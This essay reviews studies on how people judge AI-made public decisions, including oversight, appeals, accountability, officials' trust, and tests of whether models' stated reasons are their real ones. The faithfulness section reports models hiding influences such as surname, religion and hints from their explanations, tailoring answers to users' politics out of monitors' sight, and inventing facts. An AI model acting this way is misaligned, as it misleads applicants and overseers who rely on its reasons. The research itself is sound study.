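The effect of oversight is large enough to be a problem. Having an overseer, rather than neither notice nor oversight, raised perceived legitimacy by 34 points, while cutting the error rate from 40% to 10% raised it by 32. So people might see a supervised program that is wrong in 40% of cases as slightly more legitimate than an unsupervised, undisclosed one that is wrong in 10%. The error rate in the stories varied at random, regardless of oversight, so participants were giving credit for an overseer who, as far as they knew, corrected no errors.

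But the 34 points probably exaggerate what oversight adds. In the worst version, participants read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which sounds like an admission of wrongdoing. Compared with notice alone, an overseer added 11 points on average. Oversight mattered most for serious decisions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It added 19 points for parole but only 2 for potholes, which is indistinguishable from zero.

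Other researchers have found no benefit from human oversight. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, oversight and the right to contest a decision, and found no evidence that oversight made the process seem fairer. In their experiment, a human checked only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. This may help explain the result, since Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people value a human who studies every case more than one who looks in occasionally. But it can't be the whole explanation, because another team found no benefit even when a human supervised every decision.

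In a later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, a case based on a system that Amsterdam proposed. Participants thought a human working with an AI was more able and more benevolent than an AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity. Mayer and colleagues named these three qualities as the grounds for trust. Participants who saw more ability and integrity also tended to see the process as fairer. Whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities had no clear effect on any of the three.

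### The right to appeal

The 2023 experiment that found no benefit from oversight did find that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

An appeal might matter more to an applicant than an overseer does, because the overseer looks at the file the AI already had. An applicant who appeals can add a medical certificate that was missing from the file, and she decides whether anyone looks at her case again.

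Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers have treated explanations as ends in themselves, when they should ask whether an explanation helps people contest the decision. A useful explanation would have to cover more than the result, including why the authority built the system. By this standard, the best-rated letters in the German experiment look less impressive. The mother learns that her chosen centres were full, but not how the city ranked the families who wanted places, so she has little to put in an appeal.

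People who face such decisions seem to want more than a notice that they may object. Yurrita interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted someone to help them understand the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

### Who answers, and to whom

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied responsibility by asking 978 people in China to imagine that an AI would calculate their welfare subsidy and that staff would confirm the amount. The researchers varied who had to explain the system's decisions (the AI itself, its developers, or the officials who operate it) and who could demand the explanation (political leaders, experts, or citizens).

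Participants preferred officials who answer to citizens. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the arrangement 0.30 points more when officials were accountable for it than when developers were. They trusted it 0.12 points more when citizens oversaw it than when political leaders did, and 0.18 points more than when experts did. The researchers had expected oversight by experts to earn more trust than oversight by citizens, and suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government.

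These effects are small. In the story, nothing goes wrong and the participant is about to receive money, so no one has much to answer for. Wang and colleagues expect the preferences to be stronger after a real failure. It is plausible that an applicant starts to care who runs the software only when it loses her file, but their study can't confirm this. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the people they recruited for failing a check on who answered to whom in the story.

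### Hearing from the people on the other side

People who lose a vote may still accept the result, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant after each vote that the decision had gone against them.

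Some participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants, arranged by an AI's prediction of how strongly each would support the proposal. They could click on a person in the chart to hear recordings of the experiences behind that person's views.

Among participants who hadn't done the interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by half as much, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The chart had no detectable effect on support for the proposals themselves, so it seems to have increased trust in the decision without increasing agreement with it.

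The interview made people feel more heard, but it didn't significantly raise their trust. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect, which was only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took defeat harder. One participant explained that when a vote went their way, "they must have listened", but after a defeat it was hard to feel heard. A city that interviews pensioners about a waiting list and then puts them at the bottom may therefore earn little goodwill by consulting them.

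The experiment also shows how to win unearned trust. The people on each participant's chart were real, but the researchers selected them so that most seemed to be on the other side. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but took hearing their own recording as a sign that the people were.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities. In the first, participants argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

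Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 with the single AI. They thought speaking for themselves and having an agent speak for them were about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI. Anthis and colleagues say that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for oneself. That figure fits only one of their measures, though, and on the ratings above agents recovered little more than half of the difference.

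In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents got more of what their users wanted if the users told them to write more or cooperate less. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation, and one felt that their agent "was steamrolled". If a housing council used such agents, residents who knew how to instruct them might get more points for their kind of household.

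### Winning and losing

The applicant might judge all these arrangements by whether she got the flat. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments on this, mostly about workplaces, with 2,794 people. In one, students imagined a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project. Either a human resources manager or an AI decided for or against them.

Losing lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points on a seven-point scale, and the AI's by 0.89. In a second experiment, on a dispute over a bonus, the drops were 2.35 for the manager and 1.51 for the AI. Winners rated the two about equally fair. Losers rated the AI fairer, by 0.72 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. So whether people won or lost affected their ratings more than whether a manager or an AI decided.

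The losers' preference for the AI is surprising, since Henning and Langenbach found that people thought automated letters less fair than signed ones. The kind of dispute may explain the difference. An intern who loses to a colleague can easily suspect the manager of liking the colleague better, while a mother who doesn't get a daycare place has less reason to think the official took sides. The AI's advantage came partly from seeming unemotional, and it shrank when Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can be biased. Participants were also given a sort of explanation: they read that the AI had considered similar cases, company policy and their own past behaviour.

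One of the experiments had a real consequence for participants, though only a small loss of time. Students took a test of how fast they could click on dots, and then an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their performance. Whatever their score, they all had to do five more practice rounds. Students who thought an AI had judged them rated the decision-maker as fairer than did students who thought a research assistant had.

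If people rate fairness largely by what they got, a city could easily misread its own surveys. If it built 30 more flats, approval of the housing AI could rise because more respondents got one, even if the AI hadn't changed. Asking separately about the result and the procedure may not solve this. In the German experiment, ratings of the two were so closely correlated (0.88) that participants hardly seem to have distinguished them.

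### Which levers have the best evidence

The table ranks the levers by how well the evidence supports them, which gives a different order than ranking them by effect size. Where possible, it converts the effects to points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Lever | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the individual case | +20 for an automated letter | Large representative sample, public decisions, support from other experiments |
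| A favourable outcome | +15 to +25 for an AI, +31 to +39 for a human | Large effects in repeated experiments, but about workplaces |
| Human oversight | +6 compared with notice alone | Several experiments with conflicting results |
| Voice | 0.7 standard deviations for hearing other people's experiences | One small experiment among losers, and one larger one with little at stake |
| Officials who answer to citizens | +2 to +5 | One experiment in one country |
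| A right to appeal | no comparable figure | One experiment |

A favourable outcome ranks second only because nobody in these experiments won or lost a public benefit. There is little doubt that people are more likely to accept a decision that favours them, but a city with 12 flats for 100 applicants can't make much use of this, because it has to refuse 88 of them.

Researchers have done little to test appeals, although Abiri and other philosophers of AI legitimacy put them near the centre of their proposals. A city could run a better test quite cheaply in its housing office. It could keep the ordinary appeal for everyone, give a random half of the refused applicants an adviser and a fixed hearing date as well, and ask both groups what they think of the office before any of them know whether they have won.

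## Tests of whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

The refused applicant can judge only the reasons in her letter. If it says she had too few points for overcrowding, she may well find that fair, as readers of similar letters did. But the city can't learn from her reaction whether overcrowding had anything to do with the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the core problem as misplaced trust, because written reasoning can persuade people even when it doesn't reflect how the model decided. The letter deserves her trust only if its reasoning is faithful to how the model decided, which researchers can test without asking anyone's opinion.

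### How the test works

The basic test is to change something in the input that should not matter, then check both the decision and the explanation. For example, the city might suspect that surnames affect its housing AI's decisions.

1. It takes 200 old files and makes two copies of each. They are identical except that the applicant's surname is Taylor in one and Okafor in the other.
2. The AI decides each of the 400 copies separately and writes a letter explaining each decision.
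3. The city looks for files whose two copies got different decisions. It finds 14. In 12 of them the AI refused only Okafor, and in two it refused only Taylor.
4. It reads the letters for those 14 files, and none of them mentions the surname.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a few changed decisions are weak evidence. But if these changes were random, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time. The surname very probably affected some decisions, and the letters did not mention it. Nobody could have noticed this from a single letter, since overcrowding and income are valid grounds for refusing a flat.

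*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the standard that an explanation should mention the inserted factor if and only if it changed the decision. A letter therefore also fails if it cites a missing certificate that made no difference. A letter openly stating that Ms Okafor was refused because of her name would pass despite the terrible reason, because the standard covers only faithfulness.

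*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports a larger version of this test, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The rejection called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, while the approval said that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

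Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. A difference this size would rarely matter to any one applicant, but it would affect thousands of people in a national benefits system. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned factor isn't always an unfair one, so someone still has to judge whether it should count.

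### What the tests have found since 2023

This line of research began with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in the questions they gave to models, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

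By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, might have been a more honest record of their reasons, but it usually left out hints that had influenced the answer when Chen and colleagues tested two such models that year. The test used six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length isn't a reliable sign of honesty.

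In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using artificial hints. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually said no again, now arguing that the comparison means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, they found contradictions in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The same Claude model does badly on the test with hints and almost perfectly on this one, so no single percentage can summarise how faithful a model is.

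Young repeated the hint test on 12 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. It acknowledged the hint in only about a third of the final answers. A housing applicant normally gets only the final answer, so the city should at least keep the chain of thought on file for the appeals panel.

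An official's own views could influence an AI in the same way. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of the user's politics. All 15 were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to suit the user when the signs were in a retrieved document, such as an email, than when they were in the user's message. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more often. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's politics by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm side without the signs.

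### Past decisions as a hidden influence

A city might also give its AI past cases as a guide. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with refund, warranty and claim requests that could go either way under a written policy. In one, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. When the researchers added three very similar past cases labelled "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six attempts. It approved the refund in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve". One reason it gave for approving was simply that the advertised hot water did not function, which met the policy's condition for a refund.

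The table shows how much changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised or lowered each model's approval rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in approvals |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 |

The last three figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a city could avoid most of this effect by paying for a larger model. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29 points. But even the largest models reacted to the facts of the past cases. With the labels removed, Opus's approval rate was 19 points lower when the past cases were strong than when they were weak, and Sol's was 27 points lower. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which past cases the software happened to retrieve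 with her request.

Following precedent can be a good reason for a decision, but the letter should then state it. Yao and colleagues measured the influence of past cases but did not count how often the models' reasons mentioned them, so their study is only suggestive evidence about whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

A city can't easily look up how a model would do on such tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they test and report faithfulness differently from each other.

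The tests are also disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A two-sentence letter has to leave something out, and the omission doesn't necessarily make it false. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. That might apply to adding up an applicant's points, but probably not to a close call that the model could make either way without writing anything down.

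### Moral leanings that no letter mentions

A model's general moral outlook can also affect its decisions, and changing a surname won't reveal it. Engel and his colleagues tested Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral on three versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save five. In the *bystander* version, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people towards one. In the *footbridge* version, someone has to push a heavy person off a bridge to stop the trolley. In the *triage* version, saving five patients results in the death of another who would otherwise survive.

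All four models were more willing than human participants to pull the lever. In the other two versions, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models did so readily.

The researchers then told the models to apply a *utilitarian* view (here, saving the most lives), a *deontological* view (treating each life as something nobody may trade for others), or a balance between them. Gemini responded well to either view, Mistral responded somewhat, and Llama hardly changed. Claude was hard to move towards the utilitarian view.

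In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found similar limits in OpenAI's models, using 41 dilemmas. GPT-4 was more utilitarian than people and essentially ignored the deontological instruction. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the utilitarian and deontological views.

These leanings may be less stable than they look. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive answers to the first question. Nine days earlier, that same question had produced a yes 30% of the time. Researchers should therefore vary the wording and repeat the test before attributing a particular moral view to a model.

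A city may ask an AI model whether to make a widow leave her four-bedroom flat so that a family of five can move in. A model that leans towards the greatest total benefit will tend to recommend the move, while one that gives more weight to individual claims will tend to recommend letting her stay. Either could produce a reasonable letter explaining its recommendation. If the city uses one model for all its cases, that leaning becomes a housing policy the council never voted on, and the policy could change when the supplier updates the model. If a hundred cities buy the same model, they may all adopt the same policy.

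The leaning may conflict with the law. Engel and colleagues point out that Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people in a building, because the state may not weigh lives against each other. They argue that democratic bodies should make such choices, not a model's designers. A council could therefore write its own priorities into the model's instructions, but it would need to check that the model follows them.

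High agreement with officials doesn't rule out a hidden leaning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that models can reach the same moral verdicts as people for different reasons, and that they cite promise-keeping much less than people do. Such a model could match every past decision and then get the first case wrong where an official had promised someone the next flat.

### Do the real reasons matter?

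One reply, familiar from the debate about opaque AI, is that officials rationalise too. Engel accepts that human brains are at least as opaque as language models, but adds that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with each other.

A stronger version of the reply is that public justification never required a record of what caused a decision. A judge may reach a verdict on a hunch and write the opinion afterwards, and an appeal court will examine the opinion rather than the hunch. If the written reasons are true, lawful and sufficient, the court has given the losing side the justification it owes them. By the same standard, the housing AI's letter would have to give a sound argument, but it would not have to describe what happened inside the model.

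This is convincing when the reasons settle the case. If the scheme requires 65 points and the applicant has 62, the refusal is justified whatever produced it, and she can check the sum. It is much less convincing when the same reasons could support either decision, as the debt ratio did in the two loan applications. Each explanation was acceptable by itself, but together they show that the stated reason did not determine the decisions. Public justification may not need a full causal record, but it needs reasons the office would also apply to the next applicant in the same position.

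Reasons must also be useful to the person who gets them. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a case based on American public housing rules. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it from getting a flat. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again. Arunkumar tested 20 models on requests that usually failed for several reasons. Among explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% left out something else the person would have had to change. The best models avoided this 92% to 99% of the time, and asking for every applicable rule helped most of the other models.

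An AI is also much easier to test than an official. A city can run 400 copied files through its software in an afternoon, but an official would soon notice the repetition. Looking inside the model has been less useful so far. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which prompt changes would alter the model's behaviour.

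For the parts of a decision that follow fixed rules, Arunkumar recommends building the explanation directly from them. The housing office could calculate which points the applicant lacked and print them in the letter. If the AI also judges whether her overcrowding is "serious", there is no formula to print, and the city would have to test what that judgment depends on by repeatedly changing details in copies of old files and rerunning the AI on them.

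## Studies with officials and policy experts

A housing official who reads an AI's refusal letter before the applicant does knows the points scheme, so she may notice that the letter cites a rule the council repealed last spring. She also has to defend the refusal at the appeal hearing. If the software takes away some of her discretion, she has a motive to find fault with it, though a heavy caseload also gives her a reason to overlook its faults.

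Officials should therefore be better than the public at judging an AI's reasons, but they still won't be neutral. Czech lawyers marked down documents labelled as AI-generated despite knowing the law. Politicians also have to think about blame. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, note that elected officials are particularly sensitive to whether voters can trace a decision to them, and expect that an official who relied on a faulty simulation would lose support.

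### A stadium evacuation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how officials came to trust an AI system. The researchers worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with five people: the senior directors for disaster recovery and reputation management, a social media director, and two emergency specialists. The team usually planned an event by improving on the previous year's plan, and didn't use simulations. One member complained that in their discussion exercises everyone was a "blank human" who behaved like everyone else.

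The researchers simulated a crowd of *agents*, artificial people whose decisions and messages come from a language model. The officials saw five versions and made no promise to use the results.

| Version | Simulated people | Scenario | Officials' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 students | Reacting online to a lockdown announcement | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 students | Leaving a simplified stadium | Listed what was missing, such as aisles, disabled people and volunteers |
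| 3 | 3,000 students and volunteers | Leaving a realistic stadium in severe weather | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000, now including relatives | Leaving the graduation ceremony | Agreed that it matched the ceremonies they knew |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Storms and bomb threats under different plans | Changed some procedures |

Li and colleagues explain this change with five mechanisms. In one, which they call the *validation filter*, the officials took a simulation seriously only if they could check it against something they knew. Online rumours worried the team, but much of the talk in an emergency happens in private chat groups or overseas, so nobody could tell whether the simulated rumours were realistic. They could check a simulation of the crowd leaving a graduation ceremony, because the ceremony happens every year and anyone can watch.

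Trust then spread from familiar scenarios to unfamiliar ones, a process the researchers call the *trust bootstrap*. The simulation reproduced an ordinary exit that took about 20 minutes, and one official said this gave the team "some baseline trust". After that, the team was willing to use the simulation to explore bomb threats.

This is reasonable only up to a point. A model that is right about people walking out to meet their parents may be wrong about frightened people, and the researchers had no chance to observe a real emergency. The check was also weaker than it sounds, because the officials judged that the model looked right only after the researchers had watched the May 2025 ceremony, discovered that more than half of the crowd were family or friends, and rebuilt the model to include them. Testing the rebuilt model against the next year's ceremony would have been a better check.

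The other three mechanisms concern what the officials contributed. Officials pointed out mistakes in the simulation, and this *fix-it response* brought out knowledge that interviews had missed. When all the agents moved at the same speed, one official asked about people with disabilities who would need a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate brings at least two relatives. The *details* of the setting mattered as much as the agents. Agents in a vaguely described stadium still behaved plausibly, so it was hard to see where the simulation stopped being useful. Finally, the officials' requirements and the simulation *developed together*. After seeing a storm evacuation, one official thought of a bomb threat, which the researchers then had to model.

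### Justifying a change

According to Li and colleagues, the officials mainly asked whether they could use the simulation to justify a concrete change in training, staffing, announcements or infrastructure, rather than whether it predicted exactly where people would walk. This fits their job, since the team writes a report after each major event on what worked and what failed, and those reports guide later plans. Even a perfect forecast of the crowd's movements would be little use to them unless it supported something they could do, and a rough one might be enough if it reliably showed which of two plans was better.

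In the simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the stadium's northwest corner cut the time it took to get 80% of people out by 23%. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' first ideas, made little difference. The exit had to go through a feasibility review, but the team could immediately change its own procedures in two ways. It revised its guidance so that volunteers would direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat. It also wrote separate procedures for different emergencies. These changes had limits, since the police take command during a bomb threat.

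An official could also use a bad simulation to justify a change, especially one she already wanted. But the simulation sometimes counted against the officials' ideas, which is reassuring. One official suggested an exit behind the stage, but it worked less well in the simulation than the northwest exit, so the team dropped it. Still, the researchers did not test whether any of the changes would make people safer.

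Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that better accuracy alone can't justify policymakers' trust in simulations, because nobody can know the right answer to most policy problems in advance. Chen says users should vary the conditions and ask whether doing so raised anything they hadn't considered. The stadium officials learned from comparing exits, but they first wanted to see the simulation match a familiar event. Chen offers no data and concedes that exploring a simulation can also produce false confidence.

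### Official reasons for Romanian bills

In Romania, a bill comes with an official statement of reasons. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested whether language models could reproduce these statements. Six models were given the changes proposed in 15 bills, without the official reasons, and asked for the most likely statement. Each model wrote five versions per bill, for a total of 450 texts.

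Another language model compared each text with the official statement. It gave scores from 1 to 5 for how many of the official arguments the text covered, how well the facts in the two matched, and how similar they were overall.

| Model | Arguments covered | Facts | Overall closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.64 | 4.40 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.37 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.09 | 4.64 |
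| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.03 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The models did best on bills that amended procedures or put European Union directives into national law, where the reasons follow a template. These bills averaged 4.53 for closeness. A bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93, because its reasons depended on local politics that the models probably knew little about, and they wrote plausible general reasons instead.

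Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. It found the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because a busy parliamentary assistant who sees the right structure and vocabulary may not check the details, though they haven't tested this on any assistants.

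No official read the texts, so the study measures how closely they resemble officials' reasons, not whether officials would accept them. The scoring is also doubtful because the judging model never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer texts higher. The GPT and Claude models wrote roughly twice as much as the Llama models, which may partly explain their higher scores.

An official statement also contains only the reasons a bill's sponsors were willing to publish. If they want to fund a monastery to please voters, they may write about preserving heritage. If a model's explanation also cites heritage, it matches the statement without identifying the sponsors' motive.

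### Pension specialists judge the explanations

In a study of pensions in China, specialists read the explanations that models gave for their predictions. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether workers without formal employment will join a pension scheme, and which of two schemes they will choose. It explains each prediction by factors such as cost, past contributions and family circumstances. The model is meant to help policymakers foresee how people will respond to a policy, not to decide anyone's pension.

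The researchers recruited 27 people, mostly with backgrounds in economics, public administration or insurance. Each participant read explanations by three unnamed models for 12 cases and rated them from 1 to 5 for soundness and completeness. Participants then learned what the worker had done and chose the explanation they trusted most.

The last column of the table estimates what would have happened if the specialists had ignored the explanations. It assumes they would have picked at random among the models that had predicted correctly, or among all three when all were wrong.

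| Model | Soundness | Completeness | Most trusted | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training on pensions | 3.14 | 2.97 | 15% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.47 | 3.40 | 36% | 39% |
| The pension model | 3.54 | 3.46 | 49% | 47% |

The two trust columns are almost the same. The specialists may well have cared about the explanations, but their choices don't clearly show it, because they already knew which models were right. The pension model had predicted 8 of the 12 cases correctly, Claude 7 and Qwen 3.

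The soundness and completeness ratings are better evidence because Li and colleagues collected them before revealing the answers. Of the 27 specialists, 24 rated the pension model above the original Qwen, which shows that training improved the explanations. The pension model's lead over Claude was very small, and only 15 of the 27 rated it higher.

A sound explanation may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. The pension model learned from explanations Claude had written for 13,322 cases. In 1,483 of these, Claude's first prediction was wrong, so the researchers gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation. About 11% of the reasoning the model learned to imitate was therefore written after Claude had been given the answer.

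### What won over people at a revenue office

Revenue NSW collects taxes and fines in the Australian state of New South Wales, and can take unpaid debts from people's bank accounts. It automated this process, and the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. The software did not take into account whether someone was too poor or ill to pay. Complaints surged, and the state's Ombudsman found that fully automating these decisions was unlawful.

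In 2018 the office introduced an AI that flags people who are likely vulnerable, so that the system leaves their accounts alone and a caseworker can offer an alternative to payment, such as a drug rehabilitation programme. For *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people involved, including developers, managers, regulators and a politician. The researchers attribute the system's acceptance to six practices: using it to help the people affected, being honest about problems, consulting many kinds of experts, testing continually, leaving room for human discretion, and keeping the system in line with the law and oversight bodies.

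The AI's purpose seems to have mattered a great deal. If it wrongly flags someone, the office only fails to collect a debt. One interviewee said this made it "incredibly easy" to gain trust, and that an AI for choosing whose accounts to take money from would have been "a completely different story". An AI that refuses people flats is closer to the second kind. A vulnerable person whom the AI misses can still lose money, as they could before, so Smith and colleagues go too far when they say that neither kind of error could disadvantage anyone.

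The need to justify decisions also led developers to choose decision trees, whose steps staff can trace, over neural networks, which are often more accurate but harder to explain. Senior managers were reassured when the staff who spoke to debtors, and not only the data scientists, could tell them whether the AI was working. Other employees feared for their jobs, so a manager held fortnightly sessions where they could ask awkward questions. One leader recalled that being open about faults lowered trust at first but raised it later.

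The office's lawyers advised that a person had to be involved in the decisions, but human discretion was hard to achieve. From 2019 an officer saw a summary with traffic-light ratings and approved the orders if every light was green. The office had to change this check over four years because of concerns that officers were rubber-stamping the orders.

The researchers didn't interview any debtors and inferred the public's trust partly from the number of complaints, which fell from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman credited the AI with the fall, but the AI probably doesn't account for all of it, because the office also began protecting a minimum bank balance in 2016 and added the officers' check in 2019.

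### Following advice and ignoring it

Keeping an official in charge helps only if she can tell good advice from bad. Following a computer's advice uncritically is called *automation bias*, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, urge researchers to take such biases seriously when they study AI in government. In their earlier experiments in the Netherlands, people read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

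Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, but a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm shortly beforehand may have made officials more careful. If selective adherence occurred in a housing office, human review could add prejudice to a fair system, because an official might accept the AI's refusals of families she distrusts and overrule its refusals of families she likes.

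Officials can also be too sceptical. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Someone who ignored all advice would score 0%, so the cadets' low figure isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

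Similar evidence comes from a public employment service where an algorithm recommends which jobseekers should join labour market programmes. When caseworkers departed from its recommendations, places went less often both to the people at highest risk of unemployment and to those who would benefit most. Officials who defend their discretion may sincerely but wrongly believe that it improves their decisions.

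### Who took part

Researchers questioned 46 people in total for the stadium, pension and Revenue NSW studies. Even if five officials chosen at random all trusted a system, the share of such officials who would trust it could plausibly be as low as 48%. These people were not chosen at random, and officials who see no value in simulations are unlikely to spend 16 months on one. The team also seems to have belonged to the researchers' own university, Carnegie Mellon, since one official mentioned it in a remark.

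Smith and colleagues chose Revenue NSW because people already regarded its AI as a success, and the office helped to arrange the interviews. Six of the 27 pension specialists claimed only general familiarity with China's pension system. Such studies are useful for learning why some officials come to trust an AI, but they can't show how many would.

### Two proposals for using AI in policymaking

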